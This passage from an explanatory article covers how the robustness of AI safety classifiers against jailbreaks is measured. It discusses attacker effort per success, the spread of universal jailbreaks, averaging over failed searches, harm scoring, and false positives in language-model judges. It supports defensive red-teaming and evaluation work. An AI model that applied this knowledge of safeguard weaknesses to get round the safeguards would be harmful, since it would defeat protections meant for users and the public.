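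The time or money spent per success is closer to what a real attacker cares about. Using their tool, for example, Redwood Research's contractors took twice as long to break the retrained injury classifier as the original classifier. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of request. The institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Once someone finds a universal jailbreak, others can copy it with almost no effort, so a long search protects a service only until the method spreads or the developer fixes it.

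The figures also depend on how testers count failed searches. The one vulnerability discovered in Anthropic's production-grade system took its finder 30 hours, but all participants together spent 1,736 hours searching. Averaging only over successful attackers leaves out everyone who gave up, which can make a defense look much easier to break than it is. Computing time is also hard to compare across years because newer attackers find more weaknesses per GPU-hour.

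Success rates and search times don't measure how much harm an answer could do. Anthropic's checklist addresses this by comparing each answer with one from an unprotected model. *JailMeter* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the chat model understands the harmful intent and gives a complete answer. A rule this strict excludes useless answers but can miss partial answers that an attacker could combine. OpenAI checks how much forbidden help a jailbreak provides and how much it weakens the model, and says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it is working with industry partners on a common rating system for jailbreaks.

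Judging harm also introduces errors. On *JailMeter*'s test data, the HarmBench method of judging with a language model had a precision of 52.7% and a recall of 80.8%, so it reported about one and a half times as many successful attacks as there really were. Even a much better judge can be misleading when real successes are rare. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), the method with the fewest false positives still counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes on one dataset. If 1,000 attacks got past a classifier but only 10 obtained a harmful answer, a judge with that error rate would add about 57 false successes. If retraining then halved the real successes to five, the recorded total would fall only from about 67 to 63. Testers therefore need people to check the recorded successes, especially once few attacks succeed.
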